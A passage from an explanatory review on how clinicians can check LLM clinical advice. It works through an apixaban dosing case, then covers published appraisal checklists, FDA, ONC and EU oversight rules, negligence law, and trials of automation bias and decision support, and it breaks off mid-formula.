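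The trials match her less well on falls, since only 753 patients in ARISTOTLE had a recorded fall in the previous year. Rao, Vinereanu and colleagues analyzed these patients separately in *Clinical Outcomes and History of Fall in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (2017). Apixaban kept its advantages over warfarin in this group, according to Healio's *Treatment effect of apixaban consistent regardless of history of falls* (2018).

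The benefit could also be smaller than it appears. The AVERROES researchers stopped the trial early because apixaban was doing so well, and trials that stop early tend to overestimate benefits. The drug's makers, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer, funded both trials. Patients took the drugs for one or two years on average, but she may take apixaban for the rest of her life. These concerns don't justify rejecting the recommendation, because the difference from aspirin was large and a second trial found apixaban at least as good as warfarin.

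### The causal check: whether another fall should end treatment

The LLM's advice to stop the anticoagulant after another fall assumes that falls cause dangerous bleeding in people who take one, and that stopping would leave them better off. Many doctors seem to share the concern about bleeding. *Balancing the risk of stroke and bleeding in atrial fibrillation patients* (Latt, Calvert and Lip, 2023) notes that many people at high risk of falls don't receive an anticoagulant.

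In the ARISTOTLE analysis, people with a previous fall had higher rates of death and major bleeding, including bleeding inside the skull. But frailty may be a confounder, since frail people are more likely both to fall and to bleed, perhaps because they have weaker kidneys or take more medicines.

*Prior history of falls and risk of outcomes in atrial fibrillation* (2014) gives some support to that explanation. In this large study, patients who had fallen also had more strokes and other clots, which the falls are unlikely to have caused. The abstract states that falls did not increase strokes from bleeding among patients on anticoagulants, but the data are too imprecise to support that. The estimated risk was 4.2 times as high in patients who had fallen, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 30.48, so the true effect could be a reduction or a very large increase.

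Falls probably do cause some serious bleeding. MDedge's *LAAO tied to fewer post-fall bleeds than DOACs in AF* describes a study of more than 1,250 people with atrial fibrillation and a previous stroke. About half took anticoagulants, and the rest had a procedure to close off the part of the heart where clots often form. Slightly more than 20% of each group fell within about two years, and those on anticoagulants had more severe injuries and longer hospital stays. It was a cohort study, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with anticoagulants reducing clotting.

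Stopping helps only if it prevents more harm than it causes. In ARISTOTLE, about 3.3 of every 1,000 patients on apixaban had bleeding inside the skull each year. If the drug prevents about 30 strokes or embolisms a year per 1,000 patients treated, falls would have to raise that bleeding rate roughly tenfold to cancel the benefit. If one such bleed is twice as bad as a stroke, a five- or sixfold increase would be enough. Her risks may be higher than these averages, so the figures are only a rough guide.

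The label has a boxed warning that stopping apixaban early increases the risk of clots. It lists active bleeding as a reason to stop, but not a fall. None of these studies compared continuing with stopping after a fall, so the LLM's rule has no direct support. She should have a prompt assessment after another fall, and an urgent one if she hits her head.

### The decision and the note

The doctor follows the recommendation to use apixaban but changes the dose and rejects the rule about falls. The doctor still needs to investigate further why the patient fell. Her blood pressure drops when she stands up, so the doctor arranges to review her blood pressure tablets. A blood count shows no sign of hidden bleeding. The patient agrees to stop taking ibuprofen.

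She tells the doctor that she fears bleeding less than a stroke that would stop her living alone. She also prefers apixaban to warfarin, which would require regular blood tests. A pharmacist confirms the dose from the label. When the doctor gives the LLM her weight, it changes its answer to 2.5 mg, but the doctor doesn't count this as further confirmation, having just supplied the missing fact.

The doctor writes this note, adding the LLM's name and version and the date:

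> This 82-year-old woman has new atrial fibrillation. She weighed 57 kg today, her creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL and her blood count is normal. She fell two weeks ago but did not injure her head. Before using AI, I thought she probably needed an anticoagulant and that we needed to find out why she fell. I asked the LLM about stroke prevention but did not give it her weight. It advised apixaban 5 mg twice daily, and stopping after another fall. I changed the dose to 2.5 mg twice daily because she meets the label's age and weight criteria, and the pharmacist agrees. I rejected the advice to stop after any fall because I found no evidence that this helps, and stopping raises her risk of stroke. We discussed stroke, bleeding and warfarin. She wants to avoid a disabling stroke and chose apixaban. I made the decision with her and am responsible for it. She will stop ibuprofen and seek urgent care for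 any head injury or bleeding. We still don't know why she fell or how much falls add to her risk of bleeding. We will review her blood pressure tablets next week. I will reconsider the drug or dose if she bleeds, falls again, weighs more than 60 kg, has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, or starts a medicine that interacts with apixaban.

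## Published checklists and what regulators require

The doctor in the apixaban case used four checks from an untested framework. There are several other published checklists. Some help clinicians question a single AI output or supervise a trainee who used one, and others help a hospital or a reviewer judge a whole tool.

### The Mayo Clinic framework

Stephenson and colleagues developed the closest thing to a bedside checklist for LLM advice, and taught it to internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic. It has three domains:

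- Internal validation: rerun or rephrase the prompt, ask the LLM to justify its recommendation, and probe for limits and uncertainty.
- External verification: compare the LLM's claims with PubMed, guidelines, trusted reference tools or the articles it cites.
- Contextual application: decide whether the verified information fits this patient's circumstances, preferences and values.

Like the tiering schemes for LLM tasks, the framework calls for more checking as the risk rises. Four physicians reviewed drafts until they agreed. They did not pilot it, but they made small wording changes after residents commented on it in the first three sessions.

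Internal validation tests whether an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. In the apixaban case, the doctor forgot to enter the patient's weight, so nothing in the prompt pointed to the lower dose, and the LLM might have recommended 5 mg 20 times out of 20. In the study of HIV drug interactions, models gave fairly consistent answers when researchers repeated a question, but experts agreed with those answers only modestly.

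A changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one. If one run recommends 5 mg and the next recommends 2.5 mg, at least one of them is wrong for this patient, and the doctor knows to look up the dose. Suppose an LLM gets 80 of 100 treatment questions right, and when a clinician reruns the prompts, 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones stay the same. Then 86% of the unchanged answers are right (72 of 84), which is only slightly better than the original 80%. Only half of the changed answers were right to begin with (8 of 16). A clinician who looked up every changed answer would still miss 12 of the 20 errors.

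Rephrasing the prompt is more useful if the new version leaves out the clinician's own opinion, because it can reveal whether that opinion steered the answer. Asking the LLM to justify its answer is riskier, because it can write a fluent argument for a wrong one. Clinicians can reasonably investigate if the answer changes, but they shouldn't count a repeated answer as a second opinion.

### What the Mayo workshop measured

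The residents learned the framework in a 30-minute workshop that replaced one of their journal club sessions. After a short talk on the limits of LLMs and how to write prompts, they spent ten minutes on a fictional patient. Each resident questioned an LLM of their choice, then compared answers in a group of two or three. The instructor presented the framework only after the residents had seen how much the answers differed.

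Stephenson and colleagues ran six workshops between July and December 2025. Of the 72 eligible residents, 53 completed a survey beforehand and 44 completed one immediately afterward.

| Residents who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Were confident they could critically appraise AI output | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| Were concerned about inaccurate AI predictions | 69.8% | 88.6% |
| Were concerned about bias | 77.4% | 88.6% |
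| Trusted AI-based clinical tools | 60.4% | 65.9% |
| Believed AI could improve health outcomes | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| Felt high or very high uncertainty about using AI | 45.3% | 32.6% |

Residents liked the session. Of the 42 who rated it, 38 gave it at least 4 out of 5.

The rise in confidence is less impressive when counted in people, from 32 of 53 residents before the workshop to 35 of 44 after it. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody could match a resident's two answers or tell who had skipped the second survey. If the nine missing responses all came from residents who lacked confidence, the confident share would have risen to 73% without anyone changing their mind. The researchers ran no significance tests and did not claim that the workshop caused the differences.

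More importantly, the survey didn't test whether residents caught more errors. Residents who feel more confident but are no better at spotting a wrong dose may check less carefully than before. They also became more concerned about inaccuracy, which is somewhat reassuring, but that too is only an opinion. A future workshop could give residents LLM answers before and after the teaching, some with planted errors and some correct, to test whether they catch more errors and whether they start rejecting good advice. It could also repeat the test months later, since this survey didn't measure retention or changes in practice.

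The instructors also noticed that OpenEvidence's answers became more consistent and closer to guidelines during the program. That is good for patients, but it made cases that show residents what can go wrong harder to find. They suggest using borderline decisions, where the benefits and risks are close and the patient's preferences matter.

### DEFT-AI and the five guiding questions

DEFT-AI is for doctors who supervise trainees using AI. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) introduced it in a *New England Journal of Medicine* review, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. They worry that trainees who hand their reasoning to AI may lose skills, never develop them, or learn the AI's mistakes. In one study they cite, more than a third of advanced medical students failed to notice wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios.

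UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* describes a model for supervising both the trainee's thinking and the use of AI. The University of British Columbia's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation*, a guide for medical students, turns this model into four questions. Students consider what diagnoses they had in mind before using AI, what evidence supports or refutes the AI's answer, whether they could defend the answer aloud to their supervisor, and whether the AI improved their reasoning or replaced it.

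Defending a recommendation aloud is a useful addition to the other checklists. A resident who recommends a drug because an LLM did will struggle when the supervisor asks why this patient needs it. But the LLM may also have given a persuasive explanation for a bad recommendation, so the supervisor still has to know the subject or look it up. The Canadian guide tells students to use AI only for study and never with real patient cases, which is stricter than DEFT-AI's purpose might suggest.

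The five guiding questions in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (2025) have a different purpose. As Healthcare Purchasing News summarizes them, they ask:

- what information the AI should present, and in what format
- whether it should appear at once, after the doctor's first review, or when the doctor turns it on
- how the system shows the way it reached its decision
- how it affects bias and complacency
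- what risks come with relying on it for a long time

These questions are for people who design, buy or study AI systems. A radiologist can't use them to decide whether a mark on a particular scan is a tumor, but could use the second question to argue for software that hides its marks until the radiologist has read the scan.

### Checklists for whole tools

The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), updated in February 2026, is for physicians without deep technical knowledge. It covers a tool's intended use, its training and validation data, its risks, its performance, and how it fits into daily work. Much of it explains how to read a model card, a standard summary of a tool's purpose, data, performance and limits. It also prompts physicians to find out what reference standard the developers used, such as a biopsy or an expert panel, and whether it matches the norms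 of their specialty. A hospital that asked this about the first Epic Sepsis Model could have learned how the model defined sepsis.

The ABCDEF framework, written for intensive care clinicians, calls for evidence that a tool improves outcomes that matter to patients and outperforms the simpler methods already in use. PROBAST+AI, published in *The BMJ* in 2025, is for people who review studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

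In the table, "not reported" means that the instrument's published descriptions give no figure or result.

| Instrument | Purpose | User | Steps | Time needed | Checks covered | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic framework | Appraise one LLM recommendation | Clinicians, especially residents | Test stability, verify claims, fit to the patient | 30 minutes to teach; time per answer not reported | Assumptions and evidence | Surveys before and after a workshop |
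| DEFT-AI | Supervise a trainee's use of AI | Clinical teachers; students in the adapted version | Diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching | Not reported | Evidence | Not reported |
| Five guiding questions | Design AI support that doesn't cause over-reliance | Designers, buyers and researchers | Format, timing, explanation, bias, long-term reliance | Not reported | None directly | Not reported |
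| American Medical Association guide | Decide whether a tool suits a practice | Physicians and buyers | Use, data, risks, performance, workflow | Not reported | Assumptions, definitions and evidence, for the tool | Not reported |
| ABCDEF framework | Judge whether a tool is ready for intensive care | Intensive care clinicians | Includes patient outcomes, comparison with current methods, clinicians' needs and a clear purpose | Not reported | Evidence, and part of the causal check, for the tool | Not reported |
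| PROBAST+AI | Judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction model studies | Reviewers and researchers | Participants and data, predictors, outcome, analysis | Not reported | Assumptions, definitions and evidence, for the study | Expert consensus |

### The missing causal check

Most of these instruments leave out the causal check. The ABCDEF framework comes closest, because it includes a check for proof that using a tool improves patients' outcomes. But a tool can help patients on average and still recommend a useless drug to one of them. The Mayo framework and DEFT-AI also lack a separate check of definitions, although the guides for appraising tools cover definitions fairly well.

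The Mayo framework may have lost the causal check when its developers adapted evidence-based medicine. Assessing a study's validity includes asking whether the treated and untreated patients were similar at the start, which is a causal question. The Mayo team turned validity into internal validation, which checks whether the LLM's answer is consistent. Residents who open a trial during external verification can still apply what they know about study design, but the three domains include no reminder to do so.

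In the 1980s, an LLM might have recommended flecainide, one of the heart drugs that increased deaths in CAST. It might have given the same answer every time and cited accurate studies of the drug's effect on extra heartbeats, and the patient might have been happy to take tablets. The recommendation would then have passed all three domains, even though no trial had shown that the drug prevented deaths.

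A clinician who likes the Mayo framework could therefore add two questions to it: "What exactly did the researchers measure?" and "Has anyone shown that this action changes the outcome?" No study has tested that combination either.

### When US regulators leave the checking to clinicians

US law treats some decision support software as a medical device and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

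1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

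Software that marks fractures on X-rays fails the first criterion, so the FDA regulates it as a device. A program that matches a patient's diagnosis to a treatment guideline could meet all four criteria.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. That description should cover the results of validation studies and the data used, so that clinicians can compare those data with their own patients. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient information. In the apixaban case, an LLM that met this standard would have noted that the woman's weight was missing.

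These disclosures would help with the assumption and evidence checks. FDA's list has no separate item for how the developers defined the outcome or whether acting on a prediction would help. The guidance is also non-binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways.

FDA does not think clinicians can independently review a recommendation when a decision is critical and urgent. It gives automation bias as a reason, noting that people under time pressure can't adequately consider other information. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the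 agency still hasn't defined "time critical", so developers can't be sure which decisions count.

Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) describes two other ways in which the 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version. FDA now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers can also give a shorter account of how the software works, as long as the user can understand the basis of the recommendation. A clinician whose software offers only one option has more reason to think of alternatives before reading it.

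Some software is exempt from FDA review because a professional is supposed to be able to check its recommendations, so that professional's check may be the only one a recommendation gets. Yet the guidance doesn't require developers to show that clinicians notice wrong recommendations, although it says that some developers may need to test usability. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, wrong answers often misled physicians even when they could read the cited passages.

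FDA has no final policy specific to devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that includes LLMs. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 asking for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), under the approach in the paper, risk would be assessed by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that general approach but wants FDA to refine it.

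### US disclosure rules end on December 28

A separate US rule gave clinicians a way to see how some AI tools worked, but the government is about to withdraw it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record systems, issued the rule in late 2023. It required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 facts, which ONC called source attributes, about each predictive AI tool they supplied, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

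The source attributes included the tool's output, its intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to read them in plain language, on the screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their hospital's leaders and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

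On October 28, 2026, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement and ends developers' duty to carry out risk management for predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on December 28, so the old requirements apply until then. ONC dropped many of the other cuts it had proposed but went ahead with this one. The American Hospital Association had asked it to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

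ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is believable, since few doctors have time to read 31 items about a sepsis score during a shift. But a disclosure can be useful even if most clinicians never open it, because the informatics team needs it to write a one-page summary for everyone else.

The change could affect most of US medicine. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data showing that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified record system in 2024. Developers may keep publishing the information voluntarily, and customers can demand it in contracts, but a small clinic has less bargaining power than a large hospital chain. Hospitals would be wise to save the current documentation before December 28 and ask for a contract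 term that requires the developer to update it with each new version.

The disclosure rule applied only to tools that came with certified record systems, so a doctor who used a separate LLM on a phone had no right under it to see how the developers had trained or tested the model.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The FDA leaves some software unregulated partly because clinicians can review it. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval under device law, as most diagnostic AI does.

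Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would not comply if its overseer had no time to look at the output or no power to reject it. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer should catch.

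These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, but the technical standards and the bodies that assess products weren't ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the date for AI in medical devices to August 2, 2028. Articles that give August 2026 or August 2027 as the deadline are out of date.

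Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a plan, agreed in May, to limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already imposes similar ones. The European Commission would settle the details in later measures, so they could still change. Existing device law continues to apply in the meantime. A general-purpose LLM that nobody markets for medical use may not count as a medical device, even if doctors ask it about patients every day.

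### How negligence law treats following or rejecting AI advice

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) analyzes how English law might treat a clinician who is sued for ignoring a correct AI recommendation or for following a wrong one. It covers AI that makes predictions or reads images, but not generative AI such as LLMs. It proposes how courts should apply existing principles to AI, so a judge might rule differently.

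English courts don't treat a doctor's mistake as negligence if the doctor acted reasonably. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. Since the *Bolitho* case in 1997, that opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny. The patient must also prove that the doctor's failure caused the harm.

Berz argues that doctors don't have to follow a tool's advice just because it is more accurate than the average doctor, since it may not be more accurate than a particular doctor with a particular patient. The case for following the advice is stronger if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it for this use, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who then rejects the advice should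 have a reason based on evidence.

If a radiologist dismisses a possible nodule that a NICE-endorsed system marked on a lung scan, a note that the mark lies on a blood vessel that looked identical two years ago would be a good defense. Writing that the software is "often wrong" would be much weaker, unless the radiologist could point to evidence that it performs badly on patients like this one.

Following an endorsed tool is usually reasonable, but the clinician must still use judgment. Berz imagines a clinician who orders no further tests because an AI tool failed to flag a brain tumor. Relying on the tool is harder to defend if the clinician used it outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it in that type of patient, or if other findings contradicted it. When the possible harm is grave and the system gives no understandable reason for its output, the clinician may have a duty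 to investigate further. Relying on the AI's conclusion is much easier to justify if an examination or laboratory test independently supports it.

Patients may also have a right to know about a tool's weaknesses. Berz argues that if developers know a system performs worse in a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may have to disclose the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis. The doctor might not have the same duty if the system simply hasn't been tested in that group.

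Good records help in either situation. Berz recommends documenting the final decision and how the clinician came to accept, change or reject the output. A hospital should also keep the output and the software version, because a doctor can't reliably recreate an LLM's answer a year later by typing in the same question. Courts may draw unfavorable conclusions when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled.

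US malpractice law varies by state, and this analysis doesn't settle how a US court would treat the same decisions, or what happens when a doctor follows an LLM that no authority has endorsed. If courts extended Berz's reasoning to LLMs, following one would give the doctor little protection, and the doctor would need a justification that didn't depend on it, such as the drug label and trial results in the apixaban case. The University of British Columbia similarly warns students in its guide that "AI assistance" is no defense for errors in their documentation.

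## Does structured checking catch errors? What the trials show

A search of PubMed, arXiv and the web found no trial in which clinicians used all four checks and researchers counted the errors they caught or tracked patient outcomes. The search wasn't exhaustive, and the framework is only about a year old. The closest evidence comes from trials of single measures, such as training doctors to question AI or making them think before they see its answer.

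### Trained doctors still followed wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

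The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes a scoring system that gave physicians points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a top diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians who received flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, those who received flawed recommendations scored 76.1% and the others 90.5%.

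These averages understate the effect of an error, because half the cases in the flawed group contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the unadjusted gap on the three with errors was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

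Both groups in the trial had the same 20 hours of AI-literacy training, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the physician Sam Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial doesn't establish that. Wrong advice still affected the trained physicians, though the training may have reduced the effect.

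Automation bias may not explain the whole gap either. A physician who spotted and ignored all three planted errors would still have lacked the good advice that the other group received, and good advice helps a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians with an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only ordinary resources. A third group with no AI would have made it possible to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

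### Warning lights beside the answer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of each recommendation and a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's abstract, the group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

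Three LLMs, not the physicians, rated confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating set the color of the light. According to the protocol on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. The trial therefore tested whether physicians respond to a warning they are given, not whether they can find errors unaided, as the four checks require them to do.

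The protocol lists the three LLMs as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the reviewers had apparently written the advice that the researchers then altered. This may not matter much for planted errors, which another LLM can often recognize. It matters more in practice, where the errors are the LLM's own and similar models may share them, so the light could be green for a wrong answer.

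The 7.6-point gain is also an average over good and bad advice, so it could include cases where a red light led a doctor to reject a correct answer. The same physicians saw both the general accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't show which of the two helped. A clinician without such a system can still look up how often the tool is wrong before reading its answer.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

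Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe an early test of whether doctors catch more errors when an AI shows its reasons, as developers have long hoped. In this 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from AI. They became less accurate when the AI was systematically biased, and visual explanations of its output didn't solve the problem.

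Newer results, for the fluent explanations that LLMs write, are no better. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none. Students may be easier to mislead than experienced doctors, but an explanation also sometimes did more harm than good in a study, reported by DHInsights (2026), that included primary care physicians, who judged pictures of skin lesions.

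The review of 45 studies that Vanderbilt University summarizes is consistent with this pattern. The review, which screened 5,850 articles, examined how clinicians' backgrounds and the design of the technology affected clinicians' attitudes, acceptance of advice and performance. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, although the studies disagreed. Clinicians' existing attitudes to AI also affected whether they took its advice. The review recommends that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians rely on AI only when its advice deserves it.

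An LLM's explanation is therefore one more set of claims to verify in the evidence check. It may include a fact that the doctor can look up in the chart or a guideline, but the doctor still needs to check.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task to make people stop and reason, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 with people making decisions about nutrition. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes how some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and how the researchers measured how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were. People relied less on the wrong suggestions when the software forced them to think than when it only gave explanations.

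The record is worse in medicine. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The two results don't directly conflict, because Sherbino and colleagues wanted students to catch flaws in their own reasoning, while Buçinca and colleagues wanted people to resist bad suggestions from a machine.

A more recent experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, comes closer to the clinician's situation. Some physicians had to make an independent assessment as well as oversee a diagnostic AI, which took longer and didn't make their oversight more effective. The researchers caution that the result might differ in realistic settings, for other tasks such as reading images, or after training that spells out the overseer's task. *Who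 Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to LLMs, also cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

These results weaken the case for having clinicians write down their own view before reading the AI's output. The Everett trial found no clear difference in average scores either. The written view is still useful as a record, but the trials give little reason to expect it to expose errors by itself.

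The apixaban case suggests why. The doctor and the LLM agreed on an anticoagulant, so comparing their opinions would not have revealed the wrong dose. An independent opinion can catch an error only if the two opinions differ on that point. The four checks can catch an error that both opinions share, because the clinician weighs the patient, reads the drug label or consults the study. A trial would have to test whether this makes the checks more effective than cognitive forcing.

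### Physicians who improved on weak advice

Doctors sometimes do much better than the advice they get. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases each. For each case, the physicians chose a combination of fluid treatment and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible combination.

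On these cases, a physician who always followed the AI's recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians actually chose one 47.1% of the time without AI and 56.3% of the time with a single AI recommendation. That improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but the physicians who saw a recommendation clearly did better than they would have by always accepting it.

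Physicians with AI managed this largely by adjusting the advice. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighboring option, such as the same vasopressor dose with a little less fluid, and these options were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. When the recommendation was good, they chose neighboring options less often than physicians without AI did. This supports treating adjusting a recommendation as a serious choice, alongside following or rejecting it.

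The physicians still did not fully distinguish good advice from poor. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't see the recommendation. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good.

Looser advice didn't protect doctors from over-reliance, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected it to. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. One physician found it frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence. A few physicians who saw a single recommendation wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient. There were only a handful of these comments, but they suggest that one clear recommendation may be easier to argue with than several options.

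### An LLM in 16 Kenyan clinics

The studies above all used written cases or pictures. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an LLM with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The 103 clinicians in the trial were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

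In AI Consult, the LLM checks the clinician, which is the reverse of output appraisal. The tool used GPT-4o to read the notes as the officer typed them, then showed green for no problems, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The officer could accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

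The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. A trial of the four checks would have the same problem if it relied on such rare outcomes.

The decisions recorded in the notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, found that clinicians with a nearly identical tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Any benefit to patients' health may take longer than 14 days to appear, or may not appear at all if most of the patients would have recovered anyway.

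The officers' responses to the red alerts are more relevant to checking. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the LLM's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284. They had rated just 82 pieces of advice as less than mostly safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to sound advice. The officers' main problem with these alerts was therefore using too little of the good advice.

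Clinicians in Kenya have also accepted harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 clinics that used an LLM tool in 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 such recommendations ended up in the final record. A checking method that only makes clinicians more suspicious would help with those 67 but could also lead clinicians to ignore more good advice.

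### When a weaker judge checks a stronger one

If the AI is right more often than the clinician, checking can lower accuracy, because the clinician will reject some good advice. There is evidence that this happens. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the trained physicians who used it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for physicians who used it. In a 2026 meta-analysis cited by Amoei and colleagues, teams of clinicians and LLMs did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone.

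An invented example shows how the loss arises. Out of 100 cases, the clinician and the AI are both right in 65, only the AI is right in 25, only the clinician is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. The clinician alone would be right 70% of the time and the AI alone 90%. If the clinician never abandons a right answer that the AI shares, the accuracy of the final decisions is:

Accuracy = both right + (adoption rate × only AI right) + (resistance rate × only clinician right)

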